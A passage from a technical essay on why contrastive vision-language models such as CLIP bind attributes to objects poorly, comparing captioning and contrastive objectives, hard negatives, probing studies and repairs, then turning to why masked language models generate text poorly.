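Contrastive training could leave binding unlearned for the reasons above. Tschannen and colleagues' comparison of captioning and contrastive models comes closest to testing whether the objective is responsible. Their captioning model, CapPa, predicts captions word by word for a quarter of the training examples, and for the rest it predicts all the words at once from the image alone. They call the contrastive model CLIP* to distinguish it from OpenAI's original CLIP.

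CapPa and CLIP* perform about equally well on ImageNet even when labels are scarce. With a linear classifier trained on ten labelled images per class, CapPa reached 59.1% and CLIP* 59.7%. On the swap pairs from SugarCrepe, however, CapPa scored 83.1% and CLIP* 63.2%. A third model, Cap, which was trained only by next-token prediction, scored 84.0% on the same pairs.

Luck in training probably doesn't explain this gap, although it did produce large gaps among the hundred runs of BERT. The two captioning models have similar scores, and CLIP* does as well on swaps as OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 63.3% when Hsieh and colleagues tested it. Size doesn't explain the gap either, since OpenCLIP G/14, a far larger contrastive model, reached only 68.6%.

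The gap between the same models is even larger on ARO, but it means much less. Cap scored 88.9% on attributes and 86.6% on relations, against 53.2% and 39.7% for CLIP*. Tschannen and colleagues also trained a version of Cap that never received an image, which made it a language model for captions.

| Model | ARO attributes | ARO relations | ARO order (Flickr30k) | ARO order (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
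| Cap | 88.9 | 86.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| CapPa | 85.7 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Cap without images | 83.7 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| CLIP* | 53.2 | 39.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |

Access to the image raised Cap's score on attributes by 5.2 points and barely changed its scores on the other three tasks. The captioning models do well on ARO mainly because they assign a higher probability to "the horse eats the grass" than to "the grass eats the horse". A contrastive model has less opportunity to learn this because its loss doesn't measure how probable a sentence is.

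SugarCrepe is much better protected, though not completely. It was balanced against two particular text-only models, and a decoder trained on a billion captions might still pick up on cues that those two missed. Caption length is also a problem for the items in which the wrong caption adds something, where CapPa scored 99.1% and CLIP* 81.9%. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *BindCLIP* that the wrong captions in this category are almost always longer, so choosing the shorter caption gets most items right. A captioning model scores a caption by its log-likelihood, which tends to fall with every additional word, so CapPa's near-perfect result on additions may partly reflect a preference for short captions. Swaps reuse the same words, so length is little help there, and the twenty-point gap on swaps is more trustworthy.

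The readout still changed along with the loss, and CapPa's can extract much more from the image. CLIP* compares image and caption through a single inner product, whereas CapPa's decoder can draw on separate vectors for different parts of the image as it processes each word of the caption. At "red" in "red car, blue dog", it can in effect pick out what is red. Both encoders may therefore record which colour belongs to which object, with only CapPa's decoder able to use that information.

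Other results from the same study suggest that the image encoders themselves differ by far less than twenty points. Tschannen and colleagues froze both encoders and trained a new decoder of the same kind on each. On GQA, a test of compositional questions about pictures, CapPa's encoder scored 55.7% and CLIP*'s 54.8%, with overlapping margins of error. On VQAv2, which covers a broader set of questions, they scored 68.3% and 66.7%. These tests do not consist of swap pairs, so the results are only a hint. A direct test would give both encoders the same readout and compare them on swaps. Tschannen and colleagues came close to this when they trained new text encoders to match each frozen image encoder, but they used these for classification and retrieval and ran SugarCrepe only with the captioning decoder.

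### Raising the reward with hard negatives

Another way to change the objective is to keep the contrastive loss and the dual encoder but supply the missing swaps, much as the firm did when it put twin floor plans in the same batch.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and called the result NegCLIP. For every training caption they generated a hard negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". For each of the $N$ images in a batch, the model then had to pick the right caption out of $2N$. The generated captions have no images of their own, so they were used only when matching images to captions, not when matching captions to images. The researchers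 also added images whose CLIP embeddings were very similar to those of images already in the batch. Accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on ARO's attribute tests, from 63% to 81% on its relation tests, and from 46% to 86% on the COCO word-order test.

Most of this improvement disappeared on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues retested NegCLIP, along with further versions they trained and a control they fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives. They tested the models on SugarCrepe's swaps and on swaps made by mechanical rules, like those in ARO.

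| Model | Swaps made by rule | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO, no hard negatives | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP, as released | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned with swaps only | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

Hard negatives bring the model close to human accuracy on the rule-made swaps. On SugarCrepe, the released NegCLIP gains 12 points over CLIP, but 7.5 of those appear without any hard negatives, so the hard negatives account for about 5. When Hsieh and colleagues trained a smaller dual encoder from scratch on COCO, adding swaps raised its SugarCrepe score by 8 points, from 60.3% to 68.4%.

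Their explanation is that the models learned to recognise sentences produced by the rule. Mechanical swaps often yield odd sentences, and a text encoder can learn to push odd sentences away from all images, which lowers the loss without any binding. Geirhos and colleagues' network took a similar shortcut with the stars and moons.

Lo reports a more systematic experiment from a companion study, also on COCO. As the share of swaps among the wrong captions rose from zero to one, accuracy on swaps rose from 62% to 70%, with most of the gain coming early, and ordinary retrieval did not change. By the formula for the one-negative loss, a scorer that ignores pairing has a loss of 0.69 nats when every wrong caption is a swap, so the reward for learning pairing is as large as it can be. Even then, the model chose the wrong caption on 30% of swaps.

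Changing only the objective does reduce the failure, as the definition of an objective-specific blind spot requires, but by just five to eight points out of a shortfall of about 35. The tiny reward for binding seems to be one cause among several. Fine-tuning on a small collection may come too late to undo what CLIP learned from 400 million pairs. The training captions and the single-vector design are the other possible causes.

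### What the captions contribute

In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) attribute weak binding to the training captions. They trained CLIP on synthetic data whose properties they could control, and found that three common features of real captions impair binding: they mention few attributes, omit objects in the picture, and favour the object the writer found most salient. Neither larger batches nor explicit hard negatives led to reliable binding, but CLIP learned to bind almost perfectly when the data had the right properties.

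Captions that mention only one of the objects in a picture could teach the model less about binding. If the picture shows a red car and a blue dog and the caption reads "a red car", the caption contains no second object for the model to confuse with the first. The model can also do well by assigning every colour word to the most prominent object in the picture.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* reaches a similar conclusion with models trained from scratch under controlled conditions. Once the training data covered enough combinations, the models learned to bind concepts in a way that generalized to combinations they had never seen. Both results show that a dual encoder can bind and that a contrastive loss can teach it to.

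These results may not carry over to web data, because small artificial worlds make accidental swaps common. With ten objects and ten colours, there are 4,050 possible scenes of two different objects in two different colours, so the exact swap of any given caption should appear about once among 4,050 random captions. Ordinary batches in such a world therefore already contain the swapped captions that hard negatives are meant to supply. Ordinary web batches do not, so better captions might help less there.

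Familiarity with particular combinations also affects the scores. According to *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, 79.8% of the true captions in ARO's attribute test contain pairings of object and attribute that also occur in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the swapped ones. A model fine-tuned on COCO could get many items right by remembering that doors are described as open more often than cats are. On synthetic pictures, the accuracy of nine versions of CLIP fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar. Hsieh and colleagues also built SugarCrepe from COCO, which may partly explain why plain fine-tuning on COCO added 7.5 points there.

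Better data can fix the failure under an unchanged loss, but the objective matters too. CapPa and Cap handled swaps far better than CLIP* after learning from the same web captions, which presumably have all three defects. Those captions must have contained enough information about binding for a model to learn it with some combination of loss and readout. They are poor training data for binding under a contrastive loss in particular, whereas a captioning loss penalises every wrong guess, whatever else is in the batch.

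### Better binding without hard negatives

This suggests a remedy that needs no artificial captions, which is to divide the real ones into pieces small enough for the pairing to matter. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, do this with SigLIP, a dual encoder whose loss judges each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Standard language software extracts noun phrases such as "a red couch" from each caption, and an additional loss matches every phrase to its image:

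$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s\, u_i \cdot c_j + b)\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector for image $i$, $c_j$ is the vector for phrase $j$, and $K$ is the number of phrases in the batch. The sign $z_{ij}$ is $1$ if the phrase comes from that image's caption and $-1$ otherwise. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $s$ and $b$ are a scale and an offset that the model learns.

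Pham and colleagues reason that the words of a long caption are enough to identify its image, whereas many images contain a couch and something red without containing a red couch. Lo's analysis helps show how much difference shorter texts could make. Suppose one phrase in 10,000 is "blue car" and one in 10,000 is "red dog". A caption would need both phrases to catch a scorer that ignores the pairing, and if the two were independent, such a caption would turn up about once in 100 million. The phrase "blue car" alone is 10,000 times more common, and it is enough to reveal the mistake on a picture of a red car and a blue dog. Shorter texts therefore raise the rate of informative negatives without anyone having to write them.

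A second loss addresses the single-vector design. An image encoder computes a vector for each patch of the picture, then merges them into one. Pham and colleagues argue that this merging mixes up nouns and adjectives from different regions. During training, they therefore use each phrase to select the patches relevant to it, and compare the phrase with those patches before they are merged. The finished model works exactly as SigLIP does, with one vector per image and one per caption.

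They compared their model with a SigLIP that they had fine-tuned on the same captions, which separates the effect of the new losses from that of the new data. They report better binding than the original model, the best results so far on SugarCrepe and a stricter successor, and equal or better retrieval. ImageNet accuracy fell modestly, which they attribute partly to the narrower training data and partly to ImageNet's focus on the most prominent object. The method changes both the loss and where in the network it applies, so its success does not show which of the two had been limiting SigLIP.

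Some recent methods still use hard negatives. Song and colleagues' BindCLIP keeps CLIP frozen and trains a new scoring module on edited captions that include role swaps. Its accuracy on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps is 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for the frozen CLIP, but that difference is within the margin of error.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* contradicts Pham and colleagues' claim that merging everything into one vector destroys the information that binding requires. Its linear probes recover which attribute belongs to which object from both CLIP's image vectors and its caption vectors, and it attributes the weakness to the alignment between the two. If that is correct, contrastive training teaches each encoder to bind but does not reward it for binding in a way that the other encoder's vectors can match.

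## Whether contrastive models lack binding information or fail to use it

What could repair CLIP's binding failure depends on whether its vectors still contain binding information. If the information is gone, no readout can recover it, but if the two encoders store it differently, a small correction might be enough. Benchmarks such as ARO and SugarCrepe cannot distinguish these cases because they only compare image vectors with caption vectors, so researchers have to examine each kind of vector separately.

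### Probing each encoder separately

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tests CLIP on artificial scenes, where researchers can produce every combination of object and colour. CLEVR scenes contain two different shapes out of three (cube, sphere and cylinder), and PUG:SPARE scenes show two animals out of twelve in realistic surroundings. Each object or animal has one of eight colours. When CLIP had to choose between a scene's true caption and the same caption with the colours swapped, it was right 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

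The researchers then froze CLIP and trained a linear probe for each object. The cube probe, for example, takes the vector of a scene containing a cube and predicts the cube's colour. The test scenes showed combinations that did not occur in training, although a single pairing such as "red cube" could occur in both. From image vectors, the probes predicted the right colour 96% of the time on CLEVR and 95% on the animals. From caption vectors, they were almost always right.

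A probe could reach about 56% on a vector that recorded only which shapes and colours were present, compared with 12% from guessing among eight colours. Such a vector would narrow the choice to two colours, and the two CLEVR objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight. As a control, the researchers also trained both encoders from scratch to predict which colours a scene contains, a task that does not require linking colours to objects. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP did better, but the control scores are well above 56%, so even these encoders had kept some binding information that their training did not reward.

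Untrained networks also keep some binding information. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* uses a stricter measure, which counts a scene as correct only if the probe ranks both of its objects above every absent one. On the animal scenes, probes scored 88% with CLIP's image vectors and 71% with vectors from the same network before training. For captions, the figures were 100% and 59%. A network with random weights passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and a linear probe can recover part of it. CLIP's vectors do contain binding information, but contrastive training accounts for only some of it.

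Binding information is also harder to recover from crowded pictures. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, probe accuracy stayed above 80% for captions but fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. Pham and colleagues' claim that merging loses information may therefore be partly right for pictures with many objects. But some of the information remains even in those pictures. A single red sphere adds no new colour or shape to a picture full of green spheres and red cubes, yet a linear classifier could detect it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. Matching the same pictures to captions was no more accurate than chance.

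### A linear map between images and captions

If both vectors contain the binding information, perhaps they only need translating. LABCLIP, the repair that the same researchers propose, leaves CLIP's encoders frozen and multiplies each caption vector $v$ by a matrix $A$ before taking the inner product with the image vector $u$:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = u \cdot A v$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so LABCLIP initially behaves like CLIP, and training changes only the matrix. It has about 590,000 parameters, compared with CLIP's 428 million. Training it raised accuracy from 58% to 95% on unseen CLEVR scenes and from 50% to 94% on the animals.

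The training batches included swapped captions as hard negatives, but the distinctions the map used must already have been in CLIP's vectors, because a linear map cannot create a distinction that its input lacks. If CLIP gave "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" the same vector, multiplying by $A$ would leave them the same, and if it gave the two pictures the same vector, no caption could score differently on them. The map had to learn which direction in the caption vectors corresponds to which direction in the image vectors. These directions matched poorly before the repair, when the cosine between the weights of the image probes and those of the caption probes on CLEVR was 0.20. After the repair, it was 0.75.

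On CLEVR, the map also reached 95% with ordinary batches, without the deliberate swaps. CLEVR has only 192 different two-object scenes, so ordinary batches are likely to contain accidental swaps. Deliberate swaps made more difference on COCO's captions, where accidental ones are rare. All the models in this table use the smaller ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | ARO attributes | ARO relations | SugarCrepe swaps |
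|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| Linear map, ordinary batches | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Linear map, swapped captions added | 69 | 82 | 74 |
| NegCLIP | 71 | 81 | 75 |

The linear map does about as well as NegCLIP, for which Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained all 151 million parameters, so most of NegCLIP's improvement does not seem to require new representations. The doubts about NegCLIP also apply to the map. More than half of the gain on SugarCrepe comes without any swapped captions, and the map, like NegCLIP, could have learned to reject odd sentences. This is possible because the image vectors have a non-zero average, whose inner product with $Av$ depends only on the caption. CLEVR avoids this problem because a red cube with a blue sphere is no odder than a blue cube with a red sphere.

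The map also generalizes poorly to pairings absent from its training data. On a version of CLEVR that withholds some pairings from training, such as brown cubes, its accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 0.25% for a fully fine-tuned CLIP. Scores so far below guessing suggest that training taught both models to avoid pairings absent from the training data. The map seems to have learned each pairing separately.

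Replacing only the readout nearly removes CLIP's failure on these scenes, so the failure counts as one of readout. This label is a little arbitrary, because CLIP's text encoder already ends in a linear map, and one could fold $A$ into that map and call the result a better representation. Either way, a dual encoder of the same design, with one vector per input and one inner product, could have handled binding in these scenes. Training did not produce the necessary weights, as one would expect if binding hardly lowers the loss.

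### Scenes as sums of objects

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* offers an explanation for why the map has to learn pairing by pairing. CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately a sum of one vector per object:

$$f(\text{red cube, blue sphere}) \approx u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

To estimate $u_{\text{red cube}}$, the researchers averaged the vectors of all scenes that contain a red cube. Sums of such object vectors, adjusted for each object's position in the scene, explain 92% of the variance in CLIP's caption vectors and 84% in its image vectors for the animal scenes. Subtracting $u_{\text{red cube}}$ from the vector of a CLEVR picture and adding $u_{\text{blue cube}}$ gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was essentially always the intended scene, with a blue cube in place of the red one. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, this succeeded in fewer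 than 40% of cases.

If each object vector were itself a sum, such as $u_{\text{red cube}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}$, then a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere would have the vector $u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}$, the same as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. Concept vectors of this kind account for most of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, up to 84% for captions and 71% for images.

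The figure for images falls to 30% when the position of the objects is ignored. If concept vectors can differ by position, they can express binding without any object vectors, because "red on the left" and "cube on the left" together imply a red cube on the left. The 30% is therefore closer to what a true bag of words would explain. For captions, position hardly matters, and the figure is 83% without it. CLIP's caption vectors are therefore much closer to a bag of words than its image vectors are.

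Binding depends on the part of $u_{\text{red cube}}$ that represents neither red nor cube. This part is small in the captions but easy to decode. After the researchers subtracted the concept vectors from the animal scenes, probes recognised single concepts only 6 to 7% of the time, but they still identified the objects 99% of the time from captions and 73% from images.

To test whether this remainder follows a rule, the researchers trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the concepts in each object. They trained on between 10% and 90% of the possible objects and tested on scenes made only of the other objects. Probes on the predicted vectors recognised nearly all the concepts but at best 17% of the objects for images and 21% for captions. Methods based on decision trees did no better. There may still be a rule that these methods could not find. But if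 each pairing's signature is more or less arbitrary, there is no reason to expect the image and text encoders to produce matching signatures for a pairing unless they are trained to, which would explain the dictionary.

The scene vectors of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, are also approximately sums of object vectors, and the same test recognised only 10% of its unseen objects. So irregular object signatures are not unique to contrastive image-text training. Dual encoders specifically need two sets of signatures to match, and matching them lowers CLIP's loss very little.

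### Dual encoders that learn to bind

The same study trained dual encoders from scratch with a contrastive loss to test whether they could learn a rule. One transformer received a scene of up to two objects, written as a string of tokens, and the other received a query naming a single object or concept. Each object combined two or more concepts, and the combinations in the test scenes did not appear in training.

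The models recognised these new objects almost perfectly when training covered enough of the possible objects. In a world of 400 objects, training had to include about half of them, but with 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest world, of 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. Encoders given pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders also learned to bind, even when the squares overlapped and the pictures were noisy.

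A simple formula describes the models that succeeded. For two objects with colours $c_1, c_2$ and shapes $s_1, s_2$, it is

$$f \approx u_{c_1} + u_{s_1} + u_{c_2} + u_{s_2} + v^{1}_{c_1} \odot v^{1}_{s_1} \odot v^{2}_{c_2} \odot v^{2}_{s_2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors number by number and the upper index says which object a concept belongs to. The sum is the same for a scene and its swap, while the product differs. Because every object reuses the same few concept vectors, the formula also yields a vector for a pairing that never occurred in training. Among some 500 trained models, those that handled new objects best tended to be those whose vectors fitted the formula best. For CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

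A contrastive loss can teach single vectors to bind, but this is only a limited defence of CLIP's training. The models that learned to bind were trained on batches with deliberate hard negatives, including objects made by swapping attributes within a scene. As in the floor-plan example, these negatives gave the models a different objective from CLIP's, one that heavily rewarded binding.

Rewarding binding was not sufficient either. When the training data covered few combinations, the models failed despite the reward, much as Gurung and colleagues' models did with poor captions. The claim about the objective therefore has to be narrower. Contrastive training on random batches of web captions does little to reward binding, and data with too few combinations can prevent binding even when the objective rewards it. Training the same models on the same scenes without the swapped negatives would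 help separate the effects of the objective from those of the data.

### Whether the geometry forbids binding

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that neither data nor training could help, because unit vectors compared by cosine cannot meet all the conditions for an ideal CLIP. One condition is that a picture of a car and a dog scores higher with "car" and "dog" than with any absent object. Another is that two pictures with swapped attributes get different vectors. They argue that meeting the first condition makes it impossible to meet the second.

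Kang and colleagues first look for the best vector for a picture of two objects, meaning the one with the highest similarity to those objects minus its similarity to all others. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best vector is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1. A red car should resemble other cars more than other things, so its vector must be the car vector plus a small shift, which they take to point towards "red". The shift is the same size for any object equally associated with the colour. For a picture of a car and a dog, one red and one blue, the sum therefore contains the car, dog, red and blue vectors in the same proportions whichever object is red.

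The argument is weakest where it moves from a ranking to an optimum. The condition requires only that present objects outrank absent ones, and many vectors satisfy it. In a toy example with four numbers per vector, "car" is $(1,0,0,0)$, "dog" is $(0,1,0,0)$ and "tree" is $(0,0,1,0)$. A picture of a red car and a blue dog is $(0.7, 0.7, 0, 0.14)$, and the picture with the colors swapped is $(0.7, 0.7, 0, -0.14)$. Both vectors have length 1 to within rounding, and both score 0.7 with "car" and "dog" and 0 with "tree". Their cosine is 0.96. If each true caption has the same vector as its picture, it beats the swapped caption by 0.04, which at CLIP's lowest temperature of 0.01 gives the true caption a probability of about 98%. Choosing the optimum would set the fourth number to zero and make the two pictures' vectors identical.

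The assumption about colour is just as important. If "red" shifts every object in the same direction, the code is a bag of words from the start. Kang and colleagues say their result holds under random changes to the shift, but binding would need changes that depend systematically on the object.

Lo proved that recognition and binding are compatible. An image must score higher with every object present than with any object absent, and higher with its own caption than with the caption of any other scene, including scenes that swap its attributes, by some fixed margin. Unit vectors in $N$ dimensions can satisfy both conditions for all scenes of up to $N/2$ objects, or 256 objects in 512 dimensions. The construction places the single-object captions along a curve on the sphere so that a hyperplane can separate any group of up to $N/2$ of them from the rest. Each group then has a region of image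 vectors that rank it correctly, and that region has room for a separate point for every pairing of the group's attributes.

The proof does not cover the conditions on Kang and colleagues' list about spatial relations, negation and the similarity between images of the same object. But it shows that an impossibility result about binding needs some further assumption, such as that caption vectors depend only on the words used. CLIP's actual vectors also count against the stronger claim, because LABCLIP improves binding merely by re-projecting them, which Kang and colleagues expected would not help.

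Lo also measured how far apart text encoders place a caption and its swap, using 675 sets of two objects and two colours. Because image vectors have length 1, the distance $d$ between the two captions is the most their scores can differ. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, $d$ averages 0.24. If an image had the same vector as its true caption, the scores would differ by $d^2/2$, or about 0.03. At a temperature of 0.01, that would give the true caption a probability of about 94%. The captions are therefore far enough apart, so the image vectors must not line up with the difference between them, which agrees with the probes.

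Keeping paraphrases close together limits how far apart a caption and its swap can be. Suppose that both have a cosine of at least $1 - \delta$ with some neutral vector, such as that of a caption listing the objects and colours without pairing them. Each then lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral vector, so the two are at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. In all 18 text encoders that Lo measured, the distance was only 25 to 35% of this maximum, so the limit doesn't explain their failures at binding. NegCLIP had the highest percentage, but it differs from the others in its training data and in how much of the network was retrained, as well as in its negatives.

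For 14 of the models, Lo found that average caption distance correlates at 0.99 with accuracy across the swap and replacement categories of SugarCrepe. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correlation is computed from averages for only five categories. Replacing a word also produces a larger caption distance than swapping two words, and it makes the item easier for a model that cannot bind.

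A real limit may appear with nested descriptions, such as "the man holding the dog that wears a red collar". Lo considers encoders that build a vector for each phrase by marking its $b$ parts with their roles, adding them up and scaling the sum to length 1, then treat the result as a part of the next phrase. A swap at the bottom changes one part out of $b$ at every higher level, so the difference it makes shrinks by a factor of $b$ each time. After $D$ levels the margin is

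$$m(D) = 2\,b^{-D}$$

With two parts per phrase, the margin is 1 at one level, 0.5 at two and 0.25 at three. Interference between random vectors of length $N$ falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so each additional level requires vectors $b^2$ times as long, where $b$ is the number of parts per phrase. Lo's simulations could resolve only two levels at $N = 512$. The limit applies only to encoders that compose phrases in this way, and other encoders could store any finite list of nested captions. The law is exact when there is no interference, but the version for vectors of finite length depends on one unproved estimate.

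### Replacing the inner product

Several repairs change how the encoders are used without changing the encoders themselves. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) cut each picture into overlapping crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". They embed every piece with CLIP, match each phrase to its most similar crop, and use the average similarity as the score. On colour swaps in CLEVR-style scenes, where each test item has two pictures and two captions, this raised CLIP's group score from 1.5% to 76.5% without any training. The score for size swaps rose only from 0.2% to 4.7%, and the score for items that exchange the number of objects did not improve.

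This is an effective repair but poor evidence that CLIP's usual vectors contain binding. A crop with one animal in it has no second animal to confuse it with, and the parser has already paired "black" with "cat". The method does the binding outside the model, as Miranda and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that it depends on externally guided structure. They therefore also trained a small transformer to match frozen patch vectors with frozen token vectors, and report large gains on unfamiliar scenes. The same transformer brought no improvement when it received only the two global vectors. LABCLIP succeeded with global vectors, but on scenes like those it had trained on, and a dictionary of pairings would probably not transfer to unfamiliar ones.

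Kang and colleagues tried a similar repair. They trained a small convolutional network to tell matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones, using the table of cosine similarities between all caption tokens and all image patches from a frozen CLIP. The training set had about 20,000 examples with hard negatives. Accuracy rose from 20% to 40% on a CLEVR binding test where chance is 25%, but only from 62% to 68% on ARO's attribute test.

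A generative model could in principle do such matching by itself. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about pictures using a pretrained CLIP image encoder. But *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* notes that Campbell and colleagues found LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at spotting an object like the red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier could do this from the vectors of the same type of encoder, though it was trained on 800 pictures of exactly this task at each level of crowding, and LLaVA was not. Still, the result suggests that having a decoder is not enough to explain why Tschannen and colleagues' captioning model succeeds on swaps. The decoder must also learn to use what the encoder provides, and theirs had a billion captions to learn from.

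### Group matching

Some of the failure may come from the way researchers score the tests. Under Winoground's group score, a model fails an item if even one of the four comparisons between pictures and captions goes wrong. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a more lenient rule. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, the model passes when the correct assignment has the higher total:

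$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

Suppose the correct pairs score 0.30 and 0.26, the first picture scores 0.29 with the second caption, and the second picture scores 0.25 with the first. Each picture scores higher with its own caption, but the second caption scores higher with the wrong picture, so the item fails under the usual rule. It passes under group matching because the correct pairs total 0.56 and the wrong pairs total 0.54. The first picture scores higher than the second with both captions, but this bias adds equally to both totals and cancels out, as does any bias towards one caption. The remaining difference depends only on the particular combination of picture and caption, and it would be exactly zero on a swap pair for a text encoder that ignores word order.

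Under this rule, the Winoground score of SigLIP-B16, a dual encoder, rises from 10.25% to 67%. The chance score also rises, from 1/6 to 1/2, because there are only two possible assignments. A model that solved a share $p$ of the items and guessed the rest would score $p + (1-p)/2$, so 67% corresponds to solving about a third of them, whereas the original below-chance score seemed to indicate that the model solved none. On ColorSwap, a benchmark of exchanged colour words, SigLIP-B16 rises from 30% to 88%, equivalent to solving about three quarters, and CLIP-B16 reaches 78%. The inner product therefore carries more binding information with natural pictures than CLIP's near-chance results on artificial scenes would suggest.

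The generative models Zhu and colleagues tested show that training a model to produce text does not guarantee binding either. SmolVLM, with 256 million parameters, scored 7.25% on Winoground by the usual rule and 61.75% by group matching, slightly below SigLIP-B16 on both. GPT-4.1, a far larger OpenAI model from April 2025, scored 69.75% and 91.38%. Zhu and colleagues describe 91.38% as the first score to surpass the human estimate of 85.5%, but the human estimate was measured by the usual rule, which is stricter.

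Group matching also uses information that a model would not normally have: that each of the two captions belongs to exactly one picture. Someone searching a photo collection for a red car and a blue dog has one caption and no guarantee of a partner picture. Group matching is therefore more useful for finding out what the scores contain than for predicting how well a model will work. It also makes no difference on SugarCrepe, where each item has one picture and two captions and the two scoring rules give the same result, so the twenty-point gap there between the captioning model and the contrastive one cannot be due to the scoring rule.

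## Why masked language models generate text poorly

CLIP's vectors hold more binding information than its inner product uses, so part of its binding failure comes from the readout. The readout could also be part of why masked language models write poorly. BERT and its successors are good at restoring a missing word, but the text they write from scratch is usually worse than that of next-token predictors of similar size.

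Masked training teaches a model to predict hidden tokens, but it does not provide a procedure for writing a sequence. Next-token training does, because the model can draw a token from its predicted distribution, append it, and predict again. With a masked model, someone has to decide how many blanks to fill at a time, in what order, and whether to revise earlier choices.

### Filling two blanks at once

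Suppose a model has to complete "She moved to" with two hidden words, and that in its training text these are "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfectly trained masked model correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. But a sampler that fills both blanks independently produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. In a text with ten such pairs, it would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts. If the sampler instead fills the first blank with "New" and runs the model again, the model gives "York" a probability of 1. This avoids the error but requires two runs instead of one.

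Independent filling is correct only if the hidden words $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent given the visible text $c$:

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid c) = p(x_1 \mid c)\, p(x_2 \mid c)$$

*Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (Azangulov, Pandeva et al., 2025) distinguishes this error from the ordinary error in a model's estimated probabilities. Better training reduces only the ordinary error. In the example, the perfect model's loss on the two blanks is $2 \ln 2$, or 1.39 nats, although a choice between two equally likely cities has an entropy of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The other 0.69 nats are the information each word gives about the other, and training can't remove this part of the loss while both words are masked.

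In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) measured the effect by hiding two adjacent words in each of 1,000 real sentences. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word; a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely words. The perplexity of the true pairs was 74.7 when they multiplied BERT's separate predictions, and 21.6 when they used a joint distribution derived from those predictions. For two words at random positions, which usually depend on each other less, perplexity fell only from 19.0 to 12.7.

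The joint distribution of two neighbouring words can be derived without changing BERT. Running BERT with one word hidden and every possible word in the other place gives its conditionals, the probabilities of one word given the other. The derived distribution is the joint distribution whose conditionals come closest to BERT's. This method needs over 28,000 runs for each pair, so it is impractical for whole texts. But it shows that BERT's predictions contain much more information about how neighbouring words fit together than is used when each word is filled in independently. The larger version of BERT has a perplexity of 104.1 under independent filling, which is worse than the smaller version's, but 15.6 under the derived distribution, which is better.

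### Conditionals that contradict each other

Torroba Hennigen and Kim had to use the closest joint distribution because a masked model's conditionals may not fit any joint distribution exactly. Suppose a phrase has two words, where the first is "brown" or "white" and the second is "cat" or "dog". A joint distribution assigns probabilities to the four possible phrases, and since these add up to 1, only three of them can vary freely. Those three determine four conditional probabilities: "cat" after "brown", "cat" after "white", "brown" before "cat" and "brown" before "dog". A masked model computes each of the four from a different input, and nothing in its design ensures that they fit the same joint distribution.

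An odds ratio shows whether they do. In any joint distribution, the following three expressions are equal:

$$\frac{p(\text{cat}\mid\text{brown})\,/\,p(\text{dog}\mid\text{brown})}{p(\text{cat}\mid\text{white})\,/\,p(\text{dog}\mid\text{white})} = \frac{p(\text{brown cat})\;p(\text{white dog})}{p(\text{brown dog})\;p(\text{white cat})} = \frac{p(\text{brown}\mid\text{cat})\,/\,p(\text{white}\mid\text{cat})}{p(\text{brown}\mid\text{dog})\,/\,p(\text{white}\mid\text{dog})}$$

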